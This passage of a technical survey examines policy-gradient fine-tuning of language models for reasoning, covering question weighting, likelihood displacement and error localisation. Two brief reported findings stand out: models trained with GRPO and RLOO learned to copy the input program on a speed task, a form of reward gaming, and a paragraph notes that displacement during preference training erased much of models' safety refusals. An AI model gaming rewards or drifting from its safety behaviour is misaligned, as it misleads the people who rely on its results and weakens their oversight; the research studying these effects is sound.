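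apart from the effect of their lower sampling temperature. It is a policy gradient, though not the one for rewards of +1 and −1 that they set out to approximate. If ReST-EM, which keeps at most 10 of 32 answers to a mathematics problem, chooses among the right ones at random, the first step of its first round falls between the two objectives. On hard problems the cap rarely matters, so the total weight of the right answers grows with the pass rate, while on easy ones it is constant.

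The next comparison uses two questions, with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.8. The last two columns show the size of the expected update, which is each weight times $p(1-p)$, the gradient of the pass rate in the two-answer model. Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the step size can offset any constant factor.

| Rule | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.8 | Update at 0.1 | Update at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
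| Keep every right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.33 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Keep at most 10 of 32 | 3.2 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Keep one of ten | 6.5 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Sample until one is right | 10 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

When the developer keeps every right answer, the easier question moves the model almost twice as far as the harder one. If the developer keeps only one right answer from ten samples, the harder question moves the model nearly three times as far as the easier one. In this example, GRPO is closer to following the pass rate than its logarithm.

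For very hard questions, keeping one correct answer out of ten samples no longer resembles the logarithm. The weight is 9.6 at a pass rate of 0.009 and 9.96 at 0.001, whereas the logarithm would give 111 and 1,000. With few samples, the rule weights all such questions nearly equally, as REINFORCE does.

### Does the weighting matter in training?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. On a single question, all the functions lead to the same solution because each rises with $p$. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model would still maximise all of them by giving only right answers. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

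Real training stops long before that optimum, and until then the weighting can matter a great deal. Tajwar and colleagues turned the logarithmic objective into a training method, MaxRL, by changing one line of a standard policy-gradient program. MaxRL computes advantages as GRPO does, but divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. It therefore uses wrong answers through its baseline. The paper's experiments compare ways of weighting questions, but they do not compare training on right answers alone with training on both right and wrong answers.

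The baseline slightly reduces the finite-sample factor. MaxRL skips groups with no right answer, so the average score over the remaining groups is no longer zero, and subtracting it changes the factor from $1-(1-p)^N$ to $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$. With ten samples and a pass rate of 0.1, the factor drops from 0.65 to 0.61.

The first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because the exact gradient of $\log p$ can be computed there as the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on the correct label. An untrained classifier with a pass rate of about 0.1% guessed a label and received a reward of 1 if it was correct. After 1,500 steps of REINFORCE with a baseline, pass rates were still below 0.3%. MaxRL came close to the results of cross-entropy training when it had 1,024 or more guesses per image. The gradient sizes also matched the theory. Cross-entropy and MaxRL had their largest gradients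 on hard images, while GRPO had its largest on images with a pass rate near one half, which is where its update in the two-answer model, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is largest.

Two further experiments used small language models and 128 samples per question. In one, a 3-million-parameter model navigated mazes it had not seen before. In the other, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct was trained for 50 passes over GSM8K. The comparison included RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the mean reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline, and PKPO, which optimises pass@16 directly. The results are in per cent.

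| Task and measure | RLOO | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, pass@1 | – | 39.6 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Mazes, pass@256 | – | 43.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K, pass@1024 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

RLOO targets pass@1 but still scored lower than MaxRL on it. PKPO also scored lower than MaxRL on pass@16, with 53.6% against 60.3% on GSM8K. This is probably because the weighting determines which questions the model can still learn from later. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO drove most training questions to a pass rate of either 0 or 1, and a group of all right or all wrong answers provides no training signal under either method. MaxRL kept a broad spread of pass rates but improved more slowly at first. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them only at about 30, so a developer who trains briefly might see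 no benefit.

The gains were smaller in larger models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples for each. They then drew thousands of answers per test question and took the most common one. The model trained with MaxRL solved 74.0% of the MATH-500 benchmark, and the one trained with GRPO solved 72.4%. On the 30 AIME 2025 questions, the scores were 26.7% and 23.3%, a difference of one question. The gap was wider on the harder BeyondAIME set, at 14.0% against 7.0%.

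Zheng, who reports no training runs, gives two theoretical reasons why the logarithm need not be the best choice. First, changing the weights also changes the length of the update, so a comparison at one learning rate partly measures step size. Tajwar and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on ImageNet but compared the language-model methods under identical settings. Second, favouring hard questions can make the updates noisier. Zheng considers weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, in which $\gamma = 0$ gives the pass rate, $\gamma = 1$ the logarithm, and larger values favour hard questions even more. With $\gamma = 2$ and ten samples, a group with one right answer gets 5.5 times the update scale of a group with ten, so one lucky success can dominate a batch. The best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on the measure the developer cares about, and on how readily training improves the model's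 answers to hard questions.

Another way to help hard questions is to give them more samples. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of samples among the questions so that MaxRL's finite-sample factor is about the same for all of them. For example, if two questions with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.8 share 20 samples, an even split gives factors of 0.61 and almost exactly 1. The method gives about 18 samples to the harder question and 2 to the easier one, for factors of 0.83 and 0.80. On ImageNet, with exact pass rates and an average of 128 guesses per image, the method raised the mean cosine similarity between the sampled gradient and the exact one from 0.43 to 0.63, where 1 means identical directions. With pass rates estimated from earlier training, it raised SmolLM2's pass@256 on GSM8K by 5.1 percentage points over MaxRL.

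The logarithmic objective also extends to graded rewards, for which a filter needs an arbitrary cut-off. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats every possible cut-off between 0 and 1 as a separate right-or-wrong test and averages the log-probability of passing across all the tests. At each cut-off, the answers that pass share one unit of credit equally. Three answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 receive weights of about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, so the best counts about nine times as much as the worst. With only right and wrong answers, the method reduces to MaxRL. In a test on making programs faster, models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program, while the best of 1,024 samples from the new method ran 7.7 times as fast.

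### Fitting the right answers completely

All these results describe one gradient step. At the opposite extreme, a developer could train until the model reproduces the distribution of its own right answers perfectly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this case. At each point in the text, the new model chooses the next token with the probability that the old model chose it, given that the answer turned out right:

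$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(\text{next token} = a \mid \text{text so far} = s,\ \text{the answer is right})$$

This is not a policy-gradient step, but the two are closely related. Russo proves that $\pi_+$ maximises the same first-order estimate of improvement that policy gradient uses, subject to a limit on how far the model may move. The data set that limit automatically. The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

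$$\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old model. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare tokens especially heavily.

At every point in the text, three quantities are then exactly equal: the relative first-order improvement, the chi-squared distance, and the variance of the success probability across possible next tokens divided by the square of its mean. For example, in the two-answer model, the pass rate rises from 0.25 to 1, a relative improvement of 3. The chi-squared distance is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. The success probability is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other, so its mean is 0.25, its variance is 0.1875, and the ratio is 0.1875/0.25² = 3.

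The third quantity shows when imitation achieves little. In Russo's example, the old policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so imitation picks it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005, although always choosing the better option would give 0.505. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating the exact procedure reaches the best policy available among actions that the starting policy sometimes takes, but this can be slow. In this example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 0.505/0.495, so it takes about 230 rounds to reach 99%.

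The slowness comes from chance that the policy cannot control, since even the better option fails almost half the time. For a language model with a consistent checker, by contrast, the finished text fully determines whether the answer is right. If the model matched $\pi_+$ at every token, it would write only right answers, and a single round would solve every training question that had a pass rate above zero. Actual fine-tuning, such as Costello and colleagues' single pass over one solution per question, falls far short of matching $\pi_+$.

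## Is the gradient of a wrong token the reverse of the gradient of the right one?

The two gradients are exact opposites only when the model gives each token a probability of one half. Otherwise they differ in size, and if a third token is very likely, they can point partly the same way. The substitution that Costello and colleagues make still gives a usable direction at a single position, never more than 60 degrees off when measured on the logits. Errors can be larger in the model's parameters, which all tokens share, and can get worse when two answers differ in only one place.

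### The gradient at a fork

At a fork, the log-probability of token $a$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log \pi(a) = z_a - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_z \log \pi(a) = e_a - \pi$$

where $e_a$ is the indicator vector, with a 1 for token $a$ and 0 for every other token, and $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities. A step along this gradient raises the logit of $a$ in proportion to $1-\pi(a)$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

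Let $a$ be the right token and $b$ the wrong one. The symmetric-gradient argument needs $e_a - \pi = -(e_b - \pi)$, which rearranges to

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_a + e_b)$$

Each of the two tokens must therefore have probability one half, and all the others zero.

If the two gradients only need to point in opposite directions, and their lengths can differ by a factor $c > 0$, the same rearrangement gives $\pi = (e_a + c\,e_b)/(1+c)$, so $a$ and $b$ must still hold all the probability between them. When only two tokens are possible, the gradients are therefore always opposite, and the less likely token has the longer one. That token is also sampled less often, which offsets the difference in length on average, as in the earlier two-answer example.

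Real vocabularies have many more than two tokens, and several may be plausible at a fork. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works out the case of $M$ equally likely tokens. The inner product of the gradients of a right and a wrong token is then proportional to $-1/M$ and each squared length to $(M-1)/M$, so the cosine between them is $-1/(M-1)$. It is −1 with two tokens, −0.5 with three and about −0.11 with ten, where the two gradients are nearly at right angles.

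### What a third token changes

When a right token has reward +1 and a wrong one −1, the probabilities cancel from the combined update:

$$(e_a - \pi) - (e_b - \pi) = e_a - e_b$$

The pair raises the right token's logit by one unit, lowers the wrong token's by one unit and leaves the rest unchanged, whatever the model's probabilities are. The substitute, $2(e_a - \pi)$, depends on all of those probabilities. The three cases below list the right token first, the wrong token second and a third token last.

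| Probabilities | Signed pair | Twice the right token's gradient | Cosine | Length of pair ÷ length of substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6, −0.2 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 1, −1, 0 | 1.9, −0.1, −1.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.04, −0.02, −0.02 | 0.87 | 29 |

The substitution works well in the first case, where the right and wrong tokens hold most of the probability. In the last case, the directions are still similar, but the signed pair is about 29 times as long. The model already gives the right token a high probability, so training on another success barely changes it, while the mistake produces a large correction.

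In the middle case, the gradients themselves are (0.95, −0.05, −0.9) for the right token and (−0.05, 0.95, −0.9) for the wrong one. Their cosine is +0.42, so they point partly the same way, because raising either token takes probability mainly from the third. Adding each update to the logits with a step size of 1 gives these probabilities:

| Update | Right | Wrong | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
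| Signed pair | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Twice the right token's gradient | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Penalty on the wrong token alone | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Training on the right token makes the wrong one more likely, and penalising the wrong token makes the right one less likely. For small steps, these side effects always occur together because both depend on the same inner product:

$$(e_a - \pi)\cdot(e_b - \pi) = \sum_v \pi(v)^2 - \pi(a) - \pi(b)$$

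Here it is 0.815 − 0.1 = 0.715. The assumption of opposite gradients requires it to be negative.

Which update is better depends on the third token. If it is another wrong number, training on the right token is better because it takes probability away from the most likely mistake. If it begins a different sound solution, as "10 × 6" does in answer B to the pen question, the same update makes that solution less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, give an example of the second case, a word problem where 7 is a right token, 6 is a wrong one and 2 might also lead to a right answer. Rewarding 7 lowers the logit of 2, while penalising 6 raises the logits of both 7 and 2 in proportion to their current probabilities. Their analysis uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies each gradient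 by that probability, so the penalty on a rare wrong token is small.

There is a limit to how far the substitution can go wrong on the logits. The cosine between the signed pair and the substitute is

$$\frac{1-\pi(a)+\pi(b)}{\sqrt{2}\;\lVert e_a-\pi\rVert}$$

The squared length of $e_a - \pi$ is $(1-\pi(a))^2$ plus the squares of the other probabilities. Those probabilities add up to $1-\pi(a)$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-\pi(a))^2$, and the length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi(a))$. The cosine is therefore at least one half.

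### From logits to shared parameters

Training changes the model's parameters, which change the logits. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, the parameter gradient of token $a$ is $g_a = J^\top(e_a - \pi)$. Gradients that are exactly opposite in the logits are also opposite in the parameters, but any other angle can change, and the 60-degree limit no longer applies.

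A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_a - g_b$ changes the two log-probabilities by

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta \log \pi(a) &\approx \eta\,\big(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - g_a\cdot g_b\big) \\
\Delta \log \pi(b) &\approx \eta\,\big(g_a\cdot g_b - \lVert g_b\rVert^2\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The change in each token's probability depends partly on the other token's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. If the right token's gradient $g_a$ and the wrong token's gradient $g_b$ were equal and opposite, the right token would gain $2\eta\lVert g_a\rVert^2$. If $g_a \cdot g_b$ is larger than $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$, both tokens lose probability. The wrong one loses more, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the lost probability goes to other tokens.

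If training adjusted the logits directly, the pair could not lower the right token's probability, since it raises that token's log-probability by $\eta(1-\pi(a)+\pi(b))$, which is positive. The probability can fall in a language model because the logits are computed from a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that the network produces from the text so far. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of $h$ with the token's vector $W_v$. Training on the pair also pushes $h$ in the direction $W_a - W_b$. If $W_a$ and $W_b$ are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, and an unrelated token's vector may align with the difference better than $W_a$ does.

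Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, demonstrated this with answers of one token each. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer by widening the gap between their log-probabilities. Each run used a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The probability of the preferred token fell at some point in every run, a phenomenon they named likelihood displacement. The largest falls, averaged over ten runs for each pair, were:

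| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants of the same word, with different capitalization or a leading space. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so the difference between their vectors contains little of that shared meaning.

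This seems to contradict a theorem of Yuan and colleagues, which guarantees that the preferred token becomes more likely when the answers are one token long. But their proof assumes that the hidden state is fixed, that only the vectors $W_v$ are trained, and that all plausible tokens are equally likely, whereas Razin and colleagues trained the whole network.

### Why nearly identical answers are difficult

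For whole answers, $g_+$ and $g_-$ are sums over many tokens, and two answers that share most of their text also share most of their gradient. Yuan and colleagues analyse the simplest localised error, where the right and wrong answers differ at one position in the middle and are otherwise identical. A step on the pair leaves the shared opening unchanged because its contributions to the two gradients cancel. The step makes the right token more likely where the answers differ, but it makes the right answer's token less likely at every later position.

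The loss arises because the words after the fork are the same but the context differs. The theorem assumes that the model finds each of these words more likely after the right token than after the wrong one. It also treats the logits in the two contexts as moving together. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the next-token probabilities in the right and wrong answers. The combined update to the logits is then

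$$(e - \pi_+) - (e - \pi_-) = \pi_- - \pi_+$$

where $e$ is the indicator of the shared word. This pushes the model towards the probabilities it has after the mistake, where the word is less likely.

The size of the loss depends on how much the mistake lowers the probability of later tokens that both answers share. Suppose two tokens are possible at a later position, and the shared one has probability 0.9 after the right token and 0.8 after the wrong one. With a step size of 1, the right answer loses 0.02 in log-probability there. If the right and wrong tokens at the fork have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer gains 0.7 at the fork, so 35 such later positions would cancel the gain. If the shared token's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the loss would be 0.24 per position, and three positions would cancel the gain. If they were 0.99 and 0.98, it would take 3,500. Routine arithmetic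 after a mistake is probably closer to the last case, where the displacement is negligible.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The right and wrong answers were "positive" and "negative", either alone or followed by the same short or long ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The right answer's log-probability rose only when the label stood alone, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The cosine between the two whole-answer gradients was negative for the single word and positive when shared words followed. At the differing word, the gradients still pointed in roughly opposite directions, as the symmetric-gradient argument suggests, but the gradients from the shared words outweighed this effect. The measured inner products were not large enough for the first-order formula to predict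 a fall, so the theory explains the pattern better than the size of the changes.

Yuan and colleagues report that Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had already observed preferred answers losing log-probability during DPO when only a few edits separated them from the rejected answers. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive loss penalizes the model whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

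Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide in ordinary preference data. They sorted pairs of chat replies by similarity, trained models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and measured the change in the preferred answers' log-probability. Edit distance did not predict the falls, whereas a score based on hidden states ranked the groups perfectly. The score takes the sum of hidden states over each answer and computes

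$$H_+ \cdot H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums for the preferred and rejected answers. It is high when the rejected answer resembles the preferred one in the model's internal representation, and also when it is simply longer. Free-form chat replies rarely differ by a single token, so this result does not rule out displacement in nearly identical mathematics solutions. It does mean that a short edit is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

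Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal more likely than another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

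### Displacement under policy gradient

DPO trains repeatedly on fixed pairs, whereas policy gradient keeps sampling fresh answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of displacement in GRPO, reported in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these questions, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the right answers' log-probability. They then repeated the test with the negative advantages set to zero, which amounts to training on the right answers alone.

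On many questions, the right answers gained several times as much probability without the penalties for wrong answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, the penalties made the right answers less likely on a substantial share of the questions. The gains were smallest where a wrong answer was nearly correct or had the correct result in the wrong format. In one example, which asked for the number of odd primes below 30, the wrong answer used the same method as the right one but left 29 out of the list of odd numbers, so it counted eight primes instead of nine. This is close to the localised error that the symmetric-gradient argument relies on, and a penalty on every token lowers the probability of the correct steps as well as the mistake.

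On some questions, though, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less from training on right answers alone than from full GRPO. Full GRPO also gave better test results, averaging 41.1% over five benchmarks against 39.8% for right answers alone. One question on AIME 2024, which has only 30, accounts for about half of that gap. A larger rise in the log-probability of the sampled right answers therefore did not bring a higher score.

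When a method follows the gradient of the pass rate $p$, its exact expected update on one question points along $\nabla_\theta\, p$. The mean score of the right answers is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, which points the same way, so a small enough step must raise their average log-probability. It also follows that the inner product between the scores of a right answer and an independently sampled wrong one is zero or negative on average. When the right answers' log-probability does fall, the cause must be something that the exact expectation leaves out, such as a small group that happens to contain near-copies, a step too large for the first-order formula, or an optimiser that rescales each parameter separately.

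*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* shows where the interference is strongest. For the same token $o$ at two places in a batch, the inner product of the gradients in the output layer is

$$(h \cdot h')\,\big(1-\pi(o)\big)\big(1-\pi'(o)\big)$$

where the prime marks the second place. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.5 in both places, the product of the last two factors is 0.25. With 0.95 in both, it is 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. Different tokens usually interact much less. When the researchers removed matching low-confidence tokens from an update, the token under study ended up less likely than after the full update in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

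These interactions are large enough to override the reward on a token's own answer. During GRPO training, the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved against the sign of that reward, in similar proportions for right and wrong answers. The pattern largely disappeared when training used only right answers. But the interference was partly useful. When the researchers had the model continue many times from individual tokens, the tokens GRPO had made more likely led to correct answers more often than the tokens it had made less likely. This was true for tokens from both right and wrong answers.

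*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that the confident tokens in wrong answers are often sound grammar or logic, such as "The answer is", and that penalising them adds noise. Each of these tokens does limited damage, because the softmax gradient shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. With two possible tokens, the gradient for a token of probability 0.99 is one-fiftieth as large as for one of probability 0.5. Penalising sound steps that the model is unsure about is therefore a greater risk, since their gradients are larger.

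### When displacement feeds on itself

The most severe case so far comes from models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to write a search query, read the retrieved text, and search again or answer. By step 140, about 60% of the 3-billion-parameter model's wrong attempts began with a good query, one that found the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO penalised those queries along with the later mistakes.

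The right answers' likelihood barely changed at first, then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients grew and training collapsed. In a test like the earlier one on mathematics, with a separate update for each question, the right answers' log-probability fell for more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140. The softmax gradient helps explain why the decline accelerated. As a token becomes less likely, the factor $1-\pi(o)$ grows, so the next penalty on a matching token does more harm.

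Another study of agents, *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), measured the interference directly. For each answer, it averaged the inner products of that answer's gradient with the gradients of the whole group, multiplied the average by the answer's advantage, and summed the results over the group. If the total is negative, the group's average log-probability falls. Just before a sudden rise in entropy, wrong answers had systematically larger inner products than right ones. After the rise, the answers were more varied, and the difference mostly disappeared or partly reversed.

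### Remedies and their results

The remedies keep the wrong answers in training but weaken or offset the part of the penalty that makes right answers less likely. In their mathematics study, Deng and colleagues use a method called NTHR, which estimates how much the penalty on each wrong-answer token would lower the probability of right answers, and reduces the penalty where that effect exceeds a threshold. For search agents, Deng and colleagues add a term to the loss, LLDS, that applies only to answers with a zero or positive advantage. If a query or final answer becomes less likely overall after an update, LLDS penalises the drop in likelihood of the tokens responsible. Without LLDS, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 200. Giving the term a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

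Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, compare each wrong-answer token with the right answers to the same question. They collect hidden states from the right answers, after rescaling and centring them, and find the 64 directions along which these states vary most. The part of a wrong-answer token's hidden state $x$ that lies outside those directions is its residual:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert (I-P)\,x \rVert^2$$

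Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the 64 directions. A small residual means the token resembles something in the right answers, so the method reduces its penalty. For example, suppose hidden states had two entries and the right answers' states varied only in the first. A token with state (3, 1) would have a residual of 0.5 and one with state (1, 3) a residual of 4.5, so the second would receive the larger penalty. With only 8 directions, the method penalised too many shared steps, and with 128 or more it no longer clearly separated errors from sound steps.

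The average scores below are in per cent. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Remedy and model | Benchmarks | GRPO | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTHR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 in mathematics | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| NTHR, Qwen2.5-3B | 5 in mathematics | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| LLDS, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 7 in question answering | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| LLDS, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 in question answering | 39.6 | 48.3 |
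| ResRL, Qwen3-1.7B | 6 in mathematics | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| ResRL, Qwen3-4B | 6 in mathematics | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| ResRL, Qwen3-8B | 6 in mathematics | 56.2 | 64.7 |

The NTHR gains rest on a few questions. One extra AIME question accounts for most of the improvement in the first row, and five extra questions on a 40-question benchmark account for all of it in the second. The LLDS gains are much larger because GRPO collapsed without the remedy. The GRPO figures there come from an earlier study's best checkpoint before collapse, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. In the same comparison, filtered fine-tuning scores 34.8% at the 7-billion-parameter size, almost equal to GRPO from the base model. In this setting, displacement seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of using wrong answers.

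ResRL also reduces the weight of right answers to a tenth, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the selective penalty. Zhu and colleagues proposed a method with the same reduced weight but an equal penalty on every token of a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues report that ResRL beats this method by 1.1, 4.9 and 2.8 percentage points for the three model sizes. The "9.4%" in their abstract is the 4.9-point gain expressed as a relative improvement. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% both before and after training with ResRL, and 79.9% after training with GRPO.

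ResRL's theory also has a gap at an exact fork, where the right and wrong tokens follow identical text. It compares the hidden states from which the model predicts each token, and at the fork these are identical. In answers A and D, the same hidden state produced both 112 and 102. That state's residual would therefore tend to be small, and ResRL would reduce the penalty on the one token that is wrong. NTHR is partly protected from this because its score multiplies the similarity of the hidden states by the similarity of the prediction errors, $e_a - \pi$ and $e_b - \pi$. The second factor is negative at a fork where the right and wrong tokens hold most of the probability.

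## Are errors in reasoning confined to a few steps?

The symmetric-gradient argument assumes that errors are localised, which combines three claims that need separate evidence: a wrong answer has an identifiable first wrong step, a few tokens decide the outcome, and the right and wrong answers remain comparable token by token after the error. The first two are often true of mathematical solutions, but the third stops being true once the answers diverge.

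### Where solutions first go wrong

To find where solutions go wrong, researchers ask people to check them step by step. PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), an influential early collection, contains step labels for model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed, and kept 3,400.

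| Source of problems | Average steps in a faulty solution | Steps where first errors cluster | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 1–4 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 1–4 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 2–6 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 2–6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts can usually locate the first error in a solution, but less reliably on harder problems. The agreement rates would be lower if they included the discarded solutions. Some errors also have no wrong token, because the experts counted a missing condition or justification as an error.

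First errors tend to come early, which is a problem for the symmetric-gradient argument. A mistake in the third of seven steps leaves four more steps that follow from it. Zheng and colleagues did not judge whether steps after the first error were right, because there is no clear answer. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3 and then does correct algebra with 2, the later lines are valid deductions from a false premise. *ProcessBench* therefore records at most one error per solution, so it can't show that errors are confined to a few steps.

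*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers questions about sound recordings, labels every step. Of 23,497 steps in 3,872 solutions, 41.27% were wrong, or about 2.5 per solution. Solutions averaged six steps, and the first error was most often at step 2 or 3. Many of these failures began with a mistake about the sound itself, so the share of wrong steps may be different in mathematics. In *MPBench* (2025), which mixes text and images, the first error was most often at step 4.

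### Measuring which tokens matter

Resampling locates errors without relying on a reader's judgement. Researchers cut a solution off after each token, have the model complete it many times from that point, and measure how often the final answer is correct. A token is decisive if adding it sharply lowers this success rate.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, ran 64 continuations from every token of 200 wrong answers by Llama-3-8B, half on GSM8K and half on MATH. They called a token critical if none of its continuations succeeded and fewer than 5% succeeded from any later token. All but one of the answers had such a token. This is less informative than it looks, because the success rate has to reach about zero by the end of a wrong answer, whether it falls suddenly or gradually. Their test of making the model choose a different token in place of the critical one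 gives better evidence. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and more than 90% of the answers had at least one success in 64 attempts.

In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token was not the mistake that a human reader marked. In MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. It can come earlier because a choice of words may lead the model into a wrong calculation later. In one example, the word "owed" led to a wrong answer every time, while "paid" often led to the right answer. It can come after the marked error because a model sometimes corrects its mistakes.

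Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden falls in the success rate. They ran 64 continuations from each token of 1,610 solutions by seven models, and called a token a cliff if the success rate dropped by more than a threshold of 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the rate. They found 709 cliffs, in only 22% of the solutions. Of the solutions with a cliff, 47.2% had more than one and 32.4% still reached the right answer. With a threshold of about 50 points, only 80 cliffs remained.

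Some of the 709 cliffs must be sampling noise. Suppose the model writes a token with probability $q$. Let $P$ be the success rate before the token, $P'$ the rate after it, and $P_{\text{other}}$ the average rate after the alternatives. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P &= qP' + (1-q)P_{\text{other}} \\
P - P' &= (1-q)(P_{\text{other}} - P') \le 1-q
\end{aligned}
$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, that token can lower the true success rate by at most one percentage point. Yet Ko and colleagues classify about 29% of their cliffs as deterministic, meaning the model gave the token a probability above 0.99, and interpret them as errors the model makes with near certainty. The one-point limit rules out that interpretation, because a near-certain error would already have lowered the success rate at earlier positions.

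A second set of continuations supports this. Ko and colleagues resampled from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong answer. The drops below come from these new samples and are averaged over their three benchmarks, weighted by the number of answers.

| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs | Drop on fresh samples, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 13 |
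| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 29 |
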